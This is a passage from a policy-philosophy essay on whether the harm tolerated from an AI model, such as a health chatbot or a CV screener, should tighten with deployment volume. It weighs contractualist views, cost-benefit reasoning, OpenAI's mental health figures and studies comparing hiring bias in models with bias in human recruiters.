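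Frick's approach also has trouble with large numbers. In one case Rüger discusses, a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner or spend the same money reducing each of 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. Frick would rescue the trapped miner because nobody else has a claim as strong, even though the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that rescuing the one man goes too far. Considerations outside contractualism, such as the much greater loss of life, then have to override the trapped miner's claim. It is hard to see why they would apply to 20 miners and not to 100 users of a health assistant, so Frick's concession makes volume relevant again when the stakes are high enough.

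Rüger's main objection is that Frick's method can reach a different verdict just because nobody knows who will die. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and will either shoot at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the 25 strong ones, leaving the people inside slightly but permanently disfigured. If we can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. Counting death as 0, disfigurement as 9.5 and full health as 10, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's method then favors letting one person die to spare 25 others a minor harm.

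This objection applies to the health assistant if all 100 of its expected deaths fall among 10,000 users with a rare kidney disease, because each of those users then faces a risk of 1 in 100. The average risk across all users is still one in a million, and a developer that never broke its results down by medical condition would keep reporting that average. Frick would accept some ignorance when finding out costs too much. But a $1 million study costs $100 per user for a service with 10,000 users and one cent per user for a service with 100 million, so larger developers have less excuse for not looking.

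Steuwer tries to solve the problem by asking whether facts about the victims already determine who they are. In one case, a dust cloud will kill the one Californian out of 40 million who has a certain genetic predisposition. She faces certain death even if no one can identify her, so Steuwer counts her complaint in full. In another case, a giant roulette wheel will pick the victim at random. Steuwer counts only a 1-in-40-million risk for each person and would permit the spin. A fatal error that affects everyone with a particular allergy is like the dust cloud, while one that depends on the random choice of words in an answer is closer to the wheel. If Steuwer is right, a developer should worry more about the allergy error, even when the expected number of deaths is the same.

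Zameska's *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (2025) compares two acts that each have a one-in-six chance of killing someone. One is firing a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person, and the other is destroying a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Zameska argues that an ex post contractualist who has to do one of them should destroy the box, because the person facing the gun certainly exists, while the box may contain nobody who is owed a justification. Rare conditions create a similar uncertainty. If one person in a million has the allergy, a service with 10,000 users probably has no user with it, while a service with 100 million has about 100. As volume grows, a complaint that probably no user has can therefore become one that some real person almost certainly has.

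### Equal treatment at small firms

Under the cap described earlier, a tool that makes 10,000 decisions could legally expose a qualified applicant to 10,000 times the extra risk of rejection allowed for a tool that makes 100 million. She probably doesn't know which tool the employer uses or how many other employers have bought it. If such a rejection wrongs her, a rule that loosens for small deployments gives her less protection from the same wrong.

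This is a strong argument against excusing small firms altogether, though it doesn't say what the common limit should be.

The cost of a repair gives small firms a partial defense, even if one considers people one at a time. In the earlier example, the repair for a 1-point gap costs $1 million and a pass is worth $500, so the gap costs each qualified applicant from the group an expected $5 per decision. If the developer recovers the cost of the repair through its prices, it adds one cent per decision at 100 million decisions and $100 at 10,000. An employer could hardly object to paying a cent to spare an applicant a $5 loss, but it could reasonably object to paying $100. Volume affects what each person can demand here because it changes the repair's cost per decision.

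The defense depends on weighing the wrong against the cost of fixing it. Someone who thinks nobody should ever lose a job because of her sex or race won't accept that cost as an excuse. A small firm that can't afford to fix its screener could also stop using it, or buy one from a developer that has spread the cost over more customers.

### A fixed floor with a limit that tightens

A regulator could combine the two approaches by guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of protection and asking more of the largest developers. If F is the largest per-decision effect allowed to any firm, the rule would be

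tolerance = the smaller of F and C ÷ (volume × severity)

If F is 0.5 percentage points, C is 100 lost passes and each lost pass has a severity of one unit, F sets the limit up to 20,000 decisions, and the cap C sets it above that.

The two parts are consistent because a firm that meets the stricter one satisfies both. Whether someone who cares about equal treatment can accept the combination depends on how the regulator chooses F. If F is set at whatever small firms can manage, their applicants still have a complaint. If the regulator could justify a gap of 0.5 point to an applicant even if hers were the only firm in the market, she gets what she is owed. Applicants elsewhere get more because protecting them costs less per person.

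The floor doesn't determine which screener to correct first if a regulator can afford to correct only one of two. Suppose the first has a gap of 0.01 percentage points over 100 million decisions, and the second has a gap of 5 points over 1,000. Correcting the first would let 10,000 more applicants pass, while correcting the second would let 50 more pass. An ex ante contractualist would start with the second, because each of its applicants faces an extra 1-in-20 chance of rejection, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the first. An ex post contractualist would consider the loss to each rejected applicant, which is the same with either screener, and would then start with the first because it affects more people. A defender of the cap would also start with the first.

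## The case that benefits grow with volume too

A cap on total harm doesn't count any good a model does. If the advice of the health assistant that adds a one-in-a-million risk of death per user each year also prevents ten deaths per million users, then it causes 10 deaths a year and prevents 100 with 10 million users, and causes 100 and prevents 1,000 with 100 million. A regulator who capped the deaths it causes at ten a year would stop its growth at 10 million users, and about 810 more people would die each year than if all 100 million could use it.

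Let v be the average benefit of one use and h the expected harm, measured in the same unit. Then

net value = volume × (v − h)

As noted earlier about whether to deploy, volume changes the size of the net value but not its sign. On this view, someone who cites the 100 deaths as a reason for a stricter limit has multiplied the harm, but not the benefit, by the number of users. If the tendency is the only source of harm, the largest tendency worth tolerating is v ÷ severity, which doesn't depend on volume.

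Cost-benefit analysts routinely reason this way, as do drug regulators when they weigh benefit against risk per patient. McKenna and Hartzog write that one has to compare the aggregate harm of an activity with its aggregate benefits, the cost of reducing the harm, or both.

Defenders of chatbots make this argument less formally. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, say that chatbots give "genuine benefit" to people who are not in crisis but are not all right either, and that heavy-handed laws could take it away. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* says that lawmakers rarely consider whether the technology helps more people than it hurts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that almost a billion people used ChatGPT and that some of them might be in very fragile states. According to TechRadar,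 Altman wanted to protect those users while letting everyone else keep benefiting.

### How much of the tendency to remove

If v is greater than h, the developer has a reason to deploy the model, but that doesn't excuse leaving a fault it could fix cheaply. With 100 million users, the health assistant causes 100 deaths but saves 900 lives on balance. If a $1 million update would prevent half of those deaths, the developer should still make the update.

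A simple model shows how the right amount of repair depends on volume. It is only an illustration, and the figures in it are invented. In the earlier CV screener example, $1 million removed the gap completely. More often the last part of a fault is the hardest to remove, so suppose that reducing the bias to a level b costs K ÷ b, where K is a fixed amount of money. Each halving of the bias then doubles the total bill. The harm that remains is volume × severity × b, and the developer wants the smallest sum of the two:

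total cost = K ÷ b + volume × severity × b

Spending more raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest where a tiny further reduction in b would cost exactly as much as it saved, which happens when K ÷ b² equals volume × severity. Therefore

best b = √(K ÷ (volume × severity))

Suppose a pass is worth $500, as before, and K is also $500.

| Decisions | Best gap | Lost passes that remain | Spending on repair |
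|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 point | 100 | $50,000 |
| 1 million | 0.1 point | 1,000 | $500,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01 point | 10,000 | $5 million |

A 10,000-fold rise in volume makes the best gap 100 times smaller, but total harm still rises 100-fold. The larger developer spends 100 times as much in total, though its spending per decision falls from $5 to 5 cents.

A fixed cap of 100 lost passes would require a gap of 0.0001 point at the highest volume. Reaching that gap would cost $500 million in this model, $495 million more than the best level, and would save another 9,900 passes. That is $50,000 for each additional pass, which makes sense only if a pass is worth far more than $500.

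The square root depends on the assumption about costs. If each halving of the bias costs the same amount as the one before, the best b is inversely proportional to volume, exactly as under the cap, even if the developer never set one.

Volume can also stop affecting the best b, because some safeguards add a burden every time someone uses the model, such as a human check on each rejection or a cautious style that makes every answer a little less useful. That burden grows with volume just as the harm does, so the best b is the same for a small service as for a large one. Altman worries about this kind of burden, as do Miers and Yeh, who argue that liability could push companies into responses that escalate distress and discourage people from talking about it. Retraining is different because the developer pays for it once, unless the retrained model is also more cautious with everyone. So a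 developer can consistently hold that the most widely used chatbot should have the most thorough retraining, but warnings no more intrusive than a small one's.

### The Hand formula

The Hand formula in American negligence law works much like this model. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, in which a barge broke loose in New York harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand asked whether the owner should have kept someone aboard, and compared the expected loss, usually written P × L, with the burden of doing so.

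For a deployed model, P × L must cover every decision the precaution would affect, while the burden of a one-time repair stays the same. The formula also applies to repairs that remove only part of a gap. Suppose two developers sell identical screeners with a 1-point gap, and each could halve it for another $50,000. The repair would save passes worth $25,000 at 10,000 decisions and $250 million at 100 million, so only the developer with 100 million decisions would be negligent to skip it.

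The large developer's duty ends at 0.01 point, though, because the next halving would cost another $5 million and save 5,000 passes worth $2.5 million.

In this simple form, the test also explains why cancellation isn't a complete defense. Hand asked about one missing precaution, and a barge owner couldn't answer him by showing that barges do more good than harm overall. Courts seldom have figures this neat, and a rejected applicant would more likely sue under discrimination law than for negligence. But the comparison gives even regulators who fully accept the cancellation argument a reason to expect larger developers to do more to fix such tendencies.

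### When the balance changes with volume

In the argument, v and h are constants, but in practice they may vary. People tend to use a tool first where it helps most, so extra uses may bring less benefit. Suppose a user's first question of the day is worth 50 cents to her, her twentieth is worth 1 cent, and each carries 5 cents of expected harm. The day's total benefit can be well above its total harm even though the last few questions do more harm than good. A limit on very heavy use might therefore be an improvement even if deployment passes the test on average.

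It isn't clear that chatbots are like this. OpenAI reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time, and the later tasks could be more valuable. Very long sessions are uncommon, at least among teenagers. They average under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2 percent go over three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). *Delusions and Harms* collected 185 first-hand and second-hand reports of trouble connected with chatbots, 42 of which described intensive use, meaning most waking hours or repeated sessions of eight hours or more.

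*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on reports from people who came forward because something had gone wrong, so a share calculated from those reports can't be used to estimate the risk for heavy users in general.

Better evidence comes from *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Participants reported whether a chatbot had treated something dangerous as normal, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. People who used AI more often were no more likely to report these harmful behaviors. This counts against the idea that harm simply rises with use, though the sample was small and the answers relied on memory.

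Harm can also rise faster than use. McKenna and Hartzog give the example of doorbell cameras with facial recognition. One camera identifies whoever comes to the door, but enough of them come close to ending anonymity in public places. If total harm grows with the square of volume, the net value is

v × volume − c × volume²

where c is a constant that sets how fast the harm builds up. The result is positive at first and turns negative once volume passes v ÷ c. Growth stops being worthwhile at half that volume, because from then on each new camera adds more harm than benefit. Here a limit that depends on volume follows from cost-benefit reasoning itself.

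The third condition concerns who gains and who loses. Cost-benefit analysts usually ask whether the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but don't require them to do so. If the CV screener saves employers time but rejects qualified applicants, v − h can be positive at every volume, but that gives those applicants no reason to accept their loss. Growth doesn't make this problem proportionally worse, but it can change the mix of people over whom v and h are averaged. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people who had thought about suicide in the past year reported about the same benefits from AI as the others, but more harm. At least one of the three harmful behaviors had been encountered by 44 percent of participants with no active suicidal thoughts, 67 percent of those with such thoughts, and 19 of the 21 who had been in hospital. If a chatbot grows by attracting more people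 in serious distress, its average h goes up even though the model hasn't changed.

### OpenAI's mental health estimates

The best-known figures on chatbots and mental illness are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that, of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

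ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number above 900 million in February but gave no new rates, and by late September it was 1.2 billion. If the rates have stayed the same, the headcounts are:

| Sign in a given week | Rate | October 2025 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 | 840,000 |
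| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million | 1.8 million |
| Emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million | 1.8 million |

The last two columns are extrapolations, and the rates may well have changed as the model and its users did. The rows also can't be added together, because some users show more than one sign, as OpenAI notes. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* nonetheless repeats a tally of 2.4 million people that combines the last two categories. But these are weekly figures, and different people may be in trouble in different weeks, so the number over a year is probably larger.

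OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare, while Platformer called the numbers "disturbingly large in absolute terms". Both descriptions are fair. Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology, said in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* that a small percentage of hundreds of millions can be quite a few people, and that AI can also give more people access to support.

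But none of these people is known to have come to harm because of ChatGPT. Like the figure for vulnerable users in the Claude study, the rates describe the state users appear to be in, and many were ill before they opened the app. Any product with a billion users will have a great many who are unwell. EMARKETER cites an estimate by the charity Mental Health America that 23.4 percent of American adults had a mental illness in the past year, though that category is far broader than signs of psychosis in a week's messages, so it can't serve as a baseline. OpenAI's detection also produces false alarms, which the company accepts to catch more real cases.

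Suppose, for illustration, that in a given week ChatGPT makes things worse for 1 percent of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning and better for 2 percent. It would then harm 12,000 people and help 24,000. With a hundredth of the users, it would harm 120 and help 240. We can't tell from the 1.2 million figure alone whether ChatGPT helps more of these users than it harms, harms more than it helps, or has no effect. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that the causes of suicide are poorly understood, which makes it hard to know what a chatbot contributed to any one death.

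The harm is unlikely to be zero, however. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations that users had submitted and found many in which a chatbot facilitated users' suicidal or violent thoughts. Fortune (2025) reported seven lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT drove people, some with no earlier mental health problems, to suicide or harmful delusions. A California court has since brought a number of such cases together. The lawsuits contain allegations, and the chat logs came from people with something to report, so neither source gives a rate of harm.

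OpenAI's figures on the model's behavior are more useful for deciding how much to repair. The company estimates that one update to ChatGPT's default model cut the share of responses that fell short of its standards by 65 percent in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80 percent in conversations about emotional reliance. On a set of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27 to 92 percent. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the remaining 8 percent is not the failure rate for ordinary responses. The standards and measurements are OpenAI's own, and the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

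This case still roughly fits the fixed-cost model. The August 2025 version may have done most of its users far more good than harm, but it was worth correcting because a single update reached hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI also paid some costs per conversation, for example by sending sensitive conversations to safer models.

### What is known about the benefits

Much of the evidence for these benefits is testimony. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* quotes a user who says ChatGPT "saved my life" by letting them talk about suicide without anyone calling the police. A woman with a similar story, quoted in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), wonders whether AI is quietly saving many more lives. The article's author concedes that such reports are anecdotes, not systematic research. Usage counts don't show whether she is right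 either. Americans send ChatGPT over 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure how many of the answers were useful.

Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed people about both the benefits and harms of their conversations with AI. About 75 percent of participants said the conversations were often helpful or a relief, and 3 percent said they were often harmful. Of the 107 who considered it very important that AI help them stay safe from suicidal or self-harming urges, 65 said it did so often or almost every time. These results strongly favor the defenders, and they come from people with serious problems. But they are the impressions of people who were well enough to answer a survey, and users may like a conversation that does them no good. Sharma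 and colleagues found that users gave more approval to conversations with a potential for distortion.

The survey partly supports the worry about heavy-handed safeguards. A fifth of participants had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional, and those at greatest risk were the least keen on having a chatbot hand them over to crisis services. Nearly everyone approved when a chatbot suggested professional help, but people who had received that suggestion were no more likely to have contacted a professional. Those whose chatbot suggested a friend or relative had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. The survey can't show that the suggestion caused this, but if it did, a developer could reduce h this way without making the chatbot less welcome to the people who need it.

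*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomized trial of Flourish, an AI app designed for wellbeing. People who used the app reported better mood, less loneliness and a stronger sense of belonging. The researchers found no effect on depression, anxiety or stress, probably in part because the participants weren't ill when the trial began. This is some evidence that a purpose-built app can benefit many ordinary users slightly, but it doesn't show whether a general chatbot helps or harms the people in OpenAI's estimates.

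## The case for comparing the model with the people it replaces

An employer that stops using a biased CV-screening model will usually hand the applications back to recruiters. If the recruiters are more biased than the model was, the applicants the model disadvantaged will be worse off. Some people therefore judge a model against the people it replaces, and accept a small bias in the model if those people had a larger one. They also count wide use in the model's favor, because every decision it takes over from a more biased person reduces total harm.

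Suppose recruiters pass qualified members of a group 2 percentage points less often than equally qualified people outside it, while the screener's gap is 1 point, as before. The effect of switching is

change in lost passes = decisions replaced × (model gap − human gap)

Replacing all of 100 million decisions about the group saves a million passes, and replacing fewer saves fewer:

| Decisions the screener makes | Passes lost to the screener | Passes lost to recruiters | Total |
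|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,999,800 | 1,999,900 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 1.8 million | 1.9 million |
| 50 million | 500,000 | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| 100 million | 1 million | 0 | 1 million |

A fixed cap of 100 lost passes would allow only the first row. The cap keeps the screener's own harm very low, but applicants lose 999,900 more passes than they would if the screener made every decision.

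On this view, the model's bias is tolerable up to the human gap of 2 points, whatever the volume. The argument avoids one weakness of the cost-benefit case, which could weigh an employer's savings against an applicant's loss. Here, the applicants who face the screener's bias would otherwise have faced the recruiters'. For each qualified applicant from the group, the screener reduces the extra chance of rejection from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100. An ex ante contractualist could defend that change to her individually, provided her own recruiter was about as biased as the average.

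### Bias among large employers

The 2-point figure is realistic. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies, starting in 2019. Each job received up to four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. The researchers assigned the names at random, so any consistent difference in employers' responses came from the names. Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0 percent of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points.

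The gap varied widely between companies. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating, with at most about one expected to be a false alarm. Those 23 accounted for nearly 40 percent of the lost contacts.

Gender was different in that employers contacted men and women equally often on average, but some firms favored men and others favored women. The gap between men and women had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across firms. A model that slightly favored women at every firm would therefore look worse than the employers' average gap of about zero, even if it was fairer than most individual firms. Which comparison is right depends on whether one thinks one company's preference for women makes up for another's preference for men, as it might for a woman who applies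 to both.

These figures also reflect employers' decisions, which may not be purely human judgment, since some of the firms may have used software to sort applications. Kline and colleagues doubt that software explains the differences between firms, because the gaps varied little with which outside company ran a firm's hiring website.

### Judges and bail

An older version of the argument concerns judges. In the United States, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the decision depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City cases to make that prediction and compared its choices with the judges'.

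Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if they had gone free. The researchers got around this problem partly by using two features of the courts: cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. This makes it possible to start with the defendants a lenient judge released and have the algorithm choose more of them to jail, until the total share jailed matches a stricter judge's. Everyone the algorithm adds was actually released, so the records show how they behaved.

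In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime (here, mostly failing to return to court) by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, has since described human decisions in criminal justice as both mistaken and inconsistent, because different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and a single judge varies from day to day.

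This is strong evidence for comparing a model with the people it replaces, because the algorithm and the judges were assessed on the same cases. But it simulates what judges could have achieved by following the algorithm exactly, and the algorithm was built to make only one prediction. A general language model reading CVs might do much worse or much better.

### Language models tested without people

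Much of the research on language models in hiring has no human participants. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, nearly repeated the audit of employers, using 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote about 24,000 pairs of applicant profiles for real job postings, each pair identical except for the names, and asked every model whether to advance each applicant to a phone screen.

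The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, advanced applicants with white names 2.12 points more often than those with Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four had no clear gap. The published gap for employers is 2.1 points in favor of white names, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Gao and colleagues give it as 1.6, which would make the model more biased than employers. The comparison is rough because the models and the employers judged different applications.

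The comparison is harder when the model's bias runs in the opposite direction from the employers'. A model that favors Black names by 1 point has a smaller gap than the employers, but the applicants it disadvantages would have been better off with a recruiter. They may also be the larger group. If they account for 500 million decisions and the other group for 100 million, they would lose 5 million passes to a 1-point gap, compared with the 2 million that the other group lost under the recruiters.

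A model can also be fairer than people in one respect and less fair in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models identical résumés with different names. The models were more likely to hire the women but recommended lower pay for them, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar offered to a man. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that models favored women and Black candidates but penalized disabled candidates. These effects were small in models trained only on ordinary text and much larger after further training to follow human preferences. An employer that compared a model with human recruiters only on race would miss the penalty for disability.

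Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer so that software can act on the most likely one without anyone reading it. The test covered 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa. Changing only the person's gender changed between 1 and 3.5 percent of the models' top answers, and five of the six models significantly favored women. The change in gender shifted the average probability of a favorable answer by at most 1.5 points. Some of the changed answers from one model, Jev, were random, since it sometimes answered identical requests differently.

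Havinga had no human baseline, so a bank can't use these figures to judge whether Jev is fairer than its loan officers. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) also tested Jev, on 572 CVs, and found small biases that came mainly from names. It supports using Jev for large-scale recruitment, with audits and human oversight, but it compared Jev with other models instead of with recruiters.

### Models and people compared directly

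Models don't always do better than people when both answer the same questions. In the hiring part of *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), human participants showed no significant preference by gender or race. The models preferred women to men, and two model families, Llama and Mistral, also preferred African Americans to white people.

The audit is the better guide to hiring, though, because it measured what employers did when they didn't know anyone was testing them, while people answering a survey may be on their best behavior. If the human gap is zero, as the survey suggests, a screener with a 1-point gap adds a million lost passes over 100 million decisions. If the human gap is 2.1 points, as in the audit, the same screener prevents 1.1 million.

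Records from real recruiters can also show a smaller gap between women and men when humans choose than when a model does. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analyzed 58,765 jobs from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters could search for candidates themselves or start with a list from a matching model. Recruiters working alone contacted women at 81 percent of the rate for men. Contacting the model's top choices automatically would have lowered that figure to 70 percent. Recruiters who looked at the model's list and then searched for more candidates contacted women at 85 percent of the rate for men.

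Replacing these recruiters with the model would therefore have widened the gap. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender from its recruiters, which may have made them fairer than most. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned its bias from the years before the site hid these details. The figures cover everyone with a CV available and don't compare equally qualified men and women. Recruiters also chose when to use the model, so the 85 percent may partly reflect the kinds of jobs they used it for.

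*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Some applicants were assigned a human recruiter as their interviewer, some were assigned an AI voice agent, and others could choose. Of those assigned to the AI, 9.73 percent received a job offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those assigned to a person. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 17 percent more likely to start the job and still be there after a month. In a survey, 3.30 percent of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98 percent of those interviewed by a person. The paper's 2026 revision adds that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

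Random assignment makes this good evidence that an AI can be a better interviewer than the people it replaces. It is weaker evidence about an AI that makes hiring decisions, because human recruiters decided whom to hire in every case. The discrimination figures also measure applicants' impressions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that the experiment covered one provider, one labor market and one type of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position with the provider after the study ended.

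### When the average person is the wrong standard

The average human gap can be misleading if some employers are much fairer than others. Suppose ten employers each make 10 million decisions about the group. In this invented example, as in the audit, the most biased fifth cause half the losses:

| Employers | Recruiters' gap | Passes lost with recruiters | Passes lost with the screener |
|---|---|---|---|
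| 2 | 5 points | 1 million | 200,000 |
| 4 | 2 points | 800,000 | 400,000 |
| 4 | 0.5 points | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| All 10 | 2 points on average | 2 million | 1 million |

Using the screener everywhere halves the total but doubles the losses at the four fairest employers. If those four keep their recruiters, the total falls to 800,000. Most of the benefit comes from the two worst employers, where switching saves 800,000 passes.

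This gives defenders of the human comparator a reason to reduce the tolerance as a model spreads. If they want to avoid making any employer's applicants worse off, the limit is 2 points while only the six more biased employers use the screener. Once the other four adopt it, the limit drops to 0.5 points. The limit depends on which employers use the screener, not on how many decisions it makes. If the fairest employers adopted it first, the limit would be 0.5 points from the start.

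People are also the wrong standard when a better model is available. If another screener costs the same and has a gap of 0.2 points, choosing one with a 1-point gap means 800,000 more lost passes over 100 million decisions, even if the chosen screener is fairer than the recruiters. Employers have such choices. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the models Gao and colleagues tested, had no significant gap by race or gender, while others had gaps of several points.

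Defenders can reply that they meant to compare the model with whatever would happen otherwise, which isn't always a decision by people. When an employer is deciding whether to automate, the alternative is its recruiters. When it is choosing a supplier, the alternative is another model, and when a developer is considering a repair, the alternative is the repaired version. I think this reply is right, but it means that being fairer than people is a defense only as long as people are the alternative.

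Human hiring can improve too. In the audit, racial gaps were much smaller at firms that contacted applicants centrally, which suggests that better hiring practices might reduce bias without a model. Once an employer has let its recruiters go, nobody can measure how biased they would be today.

### Decisions nobody used to make

The calculation assumes that each of the model's decisions replaces one that a person would have made. But a model is so cheap that people may use it for decisions they would never have paid anyone to make. Havinga's test involved more than 19,000 requests per model, not counting repeats, and all the requests to Jev's developer together cost about a dollar.

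With new decisions included, the formula becomes

change in lost passes = replaced decisions × (model gap − human gap) + new decisions × model gap

If 40 million of the screener's 100 million decisions replace a recruiter's and 60 million are new, the screener prevents 400,000 lost passes among the replaced decisions and causes 600,000 among the new ones. That is a net increase of 200,000 lost passes, even though the screener is half as biased as the recruiters. With gaps of this size, it does more harm than good once new decisions outnumber the ones it replaces.

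Whether a new decision adds harm depends on what would have happened to the person without it. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and its recruiters used to read only the first 200. If the screener reads all of them, the other 800 applicants get a chance they didn't have before. A gap of 1 point among them is still unfair, but even those in the disadvantaged group may be better off than when nobody read their applications. It would be different if the employer began using the model to rate its existing staff every week and dismiss the lowest-rated. Those employees didn't face that risk before, so comparing the model with a manager who never made weekly ratings doesn't excuse its bias. A developer that defends its model by comparing it with people should therefore know how many of the model's decisions replace human ones.

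### Whether human review removes the bias

Many employers have a person check the model's recommendations, but people often adopt its biases. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people complete 1,526 screening tasks, each time choosing three of five candidates to interview. Participants chose white and nonwhite candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When a simulated AI favored one group, they favored that group too, up to 90 percent of the time. Some followed biased recommendations that they thought were poor.

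The simulated biases were far larger than 1 point, and in the most extreme condition the AI recommended candidates from only one group. A reviewer would be even less likely to notice a mild tendency.

The Jobindex recruiters did somewhat better. On jobs where they looked at the model's list, its top choices included women at 71 percent of the rate for men. Among the candidates they contacted from the list, the recruiters raised this to 79 percent, closing a little over a quarter of the gap. The recruiters were professionals who could also search for other candidates, whereas participants in the experiment had only five to choose from.

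The comparison can favor the model even if review removes only some of the bias. If reviewers corrected a quarter of the screener's gap, 0.75 points would remain, well below the recruiters' 2. But the participants whom Wilson and colleagues studied had been even-handed without the AI, so a biased assistant made their decisions worse. An employer should measure the gap with the model and the reviewer working together, then compare it with the gap its recruiters had on their own.

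### Whether to expect more of machines

Many people want a machine to be much better than a person before they accept it. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people and estimated that self-driving cars would need to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate the risk.

Attitudes to AI at work are more mixed. Kaya and Bogers cite one study in which people thought AI made fairer hiring decisions than humans and another in which applicants thought AI résumé screening was less fair. When Jabarian and Henkel let applicants choose their interviewer, 78 percent chose the AI.

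If the screener had to be four times as fair as the recruiters, its gap could be no more than 0.5 points. Suppose its gap is 1 point and reaching 0.5 would take another year of work. At 100 million decisions a year, applicants would lose a million more passes during that year with the recruiters than with the screener. An applicant who loses a pass because of her group is no better off if a person was responsible, so her loss alone can't justify the stricter standard.

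There are better reasons to require a safety margin over the human average. The average driver's record includes the accidents of drunk and reckless drivers, so a careful driver could increase her own risk by switching to a car that is only slightly safer than average. Similarly, applicants to the four fairest employers could face more bias if those employers switched to a model that is only slightly fairer than average. A margin also makes sense when the model's gap is uncertain and the change would be hard to reverse. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds the concern that a widely shared model could spread one set of biases across firms whose recruiters used to differ.

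A model is also easier to correct than thousands of recruiters. That is a good reason to require the developer to keep reducing the gap after release, but not to keep using recruiters with a 2-point gap until the screener's gap falls to 0.5 points.

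## The case that shared errors matter more than volume

Different recruiters make different mistakes, so an applicant wrongly rejected by one has a reasonable chance with the next. If one model replaces them all, she may get the same wrong answer wherever she applies. Some people think this is the real danger in a widely used model, and that volume is only a rough sign of it. They would ask how many of a person's options depend on the same error, how many errors can happen at once, and how hard it would be to undo them.

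Volume can be a poor guide to the harm from shared errors. Suppose one AI hiring screener makes 100 million decisions a year across fifty countries, but no applicant encounters it at more than one in twenty of the employers they apply to. Another makes only 10,000 a year, but for the ten hospitals that employ every nurse in a region. A nurse whom the second screener wrongly rejects has to move or change careers, yet a limit based on volume would be far stricter for the first.

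### When more of something becomes different

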